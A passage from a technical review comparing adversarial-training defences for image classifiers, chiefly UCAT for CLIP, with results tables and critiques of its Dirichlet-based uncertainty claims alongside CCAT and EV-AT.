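The similarity lies between −1 and 1, so no parameter can be below 1. Training adjusts the part of CLIP that processes images and leaves the text part unchanged. The loss for a perturbed image is

cross-entropy with the correct label + λ KL[Dirichlet for the perturbed image || Dirichlet for the unaltered image]

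The unaltered image supplies the target, so this is the reverse KL. Lu and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet with two steps of PGD and a bound of one pixel level, then tested on 16 data sets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent with different additions to the cross-entropy loss:

| Addition to cross-entropy | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.83 | 28.74 |
| Forward KL between class probabilities | 45.03 | 29.13 |
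| Reverse KL between class probabilities | 45.05 | 28.80 |
| Forward KL between Dirichlets | 36.72 | 24.36 |
| Reverse KL between Dirichlets | 54.17 | 30.58 |

The direction of the KL divergence made almost no difference for class probabilities, but for Dirichlets the reverse KL was better by 17 points on unaltered images and 6 points under attack. If both directions used the same weight λ, part of the gap may have arisen because that weight suited only one of them.

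Lu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper and attribute the result to mode-seeking, but that is unlikely because a Dirichlet whose parameters are all above 1 has a single peak. The 2019 paper's argument about conflicting labels doesn't directly apply either, since each perturbed image has its own target. The gradient problem that Ryabinin and colleagues found with many classes may matter more, since TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

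UCAT's gain over other defences for CLIP was mainly in accuracy on unaltered images. It averaged 54.2% on these images and 30.6% under AutoAttack, while TGA-ZSR, a competing method, averaged 49.9% and 30.5%. The original CLIP model had 64.5% and 0.5%. When both defences trained with ten PGD steps and a bound of two levels, UCAT was more robust (20.7% against 12.3%) but less accurate on unaltered images (45.2% against 53.3%).

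Lu and colleagues also report that their method has lower calibration error under AutoAttack than the other defences, and that it more consistently gives attacked images higher entropy than unaltered ones. As with EV-AT, the alignment term can't directly cause the higher entropy, because it is lowest when the two outputs match.

The absolute precision is also hard to interpret as evidence. Even a label with zero similarity to the image has a concentration parameter of about 1.6 million, so the Dirichlet is nearly always extremely sharp. Lu and colleagues apply a smoothing function and use different temperatures for data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty to get usable values, so their uncertainty scores do not come directly from the Dirichlet in the training loss.

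### Comparison with the 2019 method

CCAT's aim is the closest to that of the 2019 method, since both train the network to be uncertain about perturbed images. CCAT doesn't use a Dirichlet distribution, so an attacker has to imitate only the class probabilities, not the precision as well.

Like prior networks, EV-AT outputs a Dirichlet, but it isn't trained toward a fixed precision or toward a wide Dirichlet for perturbed images. It uses the KL divergence from the output to a flat Dirichlet only to penalize evidence for wrong classes. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical limits of evidential uncertainty but argue that its rankings often work well in practice. Their rejection rule uses the entropy of the Dirichlet's mean, which doesn't depend on the precision.

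UCAT keeps the exponential form of the concentration parameters and the reverse KL between Dirichlets, but uses them for stability instead of flagging.

None of the three was compared with a prior network. Neither Stutz and colleagues nor Sournac and colleagues cite the 2019 paper. Lu and colleagues cite it, but their only baselines are CLIP and other defences for CLIP.
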